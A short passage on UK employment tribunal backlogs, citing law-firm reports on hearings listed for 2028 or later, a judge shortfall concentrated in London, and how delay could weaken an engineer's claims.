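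Hearing dates are a better guide. Herrington Carmichael's *Employment tribunals under strain* reports that tribunals in some London and south-eastern regions are listing five-day hearings for 2028 or 2029. The engineer's case would probably need at least five days, given its three claims and the number of managers who might give evidence. The tribunal service is also short of judges. It wanted to recruit 36 but found the equivalent of 25.5, and didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026) notes that the whole shortfall is in London.

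Delay could affect the result. Spencer West's *Employment tribunals feel weight of claims as hearing dates stretch to 2030* quotes a lawyer whose client's case, about a 2024 dismissal, is unlikely to reach a final hearing before 2028. The lawyer warns that by then witnesses may have left the employer and memories may have faded. That would make the notes of the engineer's meetings even more important.

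An appeal could add years. David Miller still does not know his full compensation, five years after Bristol dismissed him.
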